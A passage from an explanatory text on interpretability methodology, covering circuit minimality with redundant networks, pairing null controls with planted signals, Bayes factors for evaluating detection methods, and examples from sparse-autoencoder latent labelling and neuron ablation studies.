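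The strict criteria also assume that the network has no redundancy. In the network with nodes A and B, the circuit with only A is minimal, but removing it leaves B, which still does the whole task. Removing the circuit with both nodes leaves nothing that can do the task, but that circuit isn't minimal, because removing either node alone doesn't change the output. No circuit in this network meets all the criteria, even though we know the network's mechanism completely. A circuit can therefore fail the minimality test because it contains useless parts or because the network contains a backup.

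### Pairing a null with a planted signal

A method that never reports anything passes every null test, and one that always reports a mechanism passes every planted test. Researchers need both error rates, which they can combine with Bayes' rule in the form of odds:

$$\text{odds after a positive result} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{positive} \mid \text{mechanism present})}{P(\text{positive} \mid \text{mechanism absent})}$$

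Suppose a method gives a positive result for 90% of the networks that have a mechanism and for 80% of those that lack it. A positive result then multiplies the odds that a network has the mechanism by 0.90/0.80 = 1.125. If the method gives a positive result for only 5% of the networks that lack the mechanism, the factor is 0.90/0.05 = 18.

| Positive results when the mechanism is absent | Factor | Probability after a positive result, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
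|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.125 | 53% | 11% |
| 5% | 18 | 95% | 67% |

A negative result from the weaker method is more informative than a positive one because it multiplies the odds by 0.10/0.20 = 0.5. A researcher who publishes only positive results would therefore leave out the stronger evidence.

The 90% figure should come from planted signals about as large as the real ones. Suppose the method's score contains noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the method reports a mechanism when the score exceeds 1.64. When no mechanism is present, it reports one 5% of the time. If a planted mechanism raises the score by 3, the method finds it about 91% of the time. If the real mechanism raises the score by only 0.5, the method finds it about 13% of the time, and a positive result multiplies the odds that the mechanism is present by about 2.5 instead of 18. A negative result is then almost no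 evidence against the mechanism, because the method would usually miss it.

The number of null tests also matters. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examines a common rule for labeling the latents of a sparse autoencoder, which picks the next word or word piece that most often accompanies a latent's activity, relative to its overall frequency. The rule rejected all 16 null latents. If those tests were independent, a rule with a true false-positive rate as high as 17% would still reject all 16 about 5% of the time.

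The study then tested whether the labels describe what the latents do. It removed each latent's contribution and checked whether the model became worse specifically at predicting the labelled word. This happened for 45% of the latents, compared with 0.5% of similarly active latents that had other labels. So the labels are informative, but more than half failed the test.

The removal test itself could have caused some of those failures, so the study also applied it to planted directions, which were calculated to influence the chosen word. In the smaller of two language models, 90% of the planted directions and 40% of the latents passed the test. If real effects are as easy to detect as planted ones, about 44% of the latents (0.40/0.90) have the effect their label suggests. In the larger model, removing the planted directions often had the wrong effect, so a latent's failure there isn't evidence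 against its label.

A null control must also remove the specific information that the explanation says the network uses. In another experiment, Yavuz chose 12 neurons in a small model that answers questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But replacing the chosen neurons' activations with those from questions about other countries hardly changed the preference, because the neurons had nearly the same activation for every question. The model needed this constant signal to answer, but the signal did not determine which city it named. The comparison with random neurons alone would have suggested that the chosen neurons hold knowledge about capitals.
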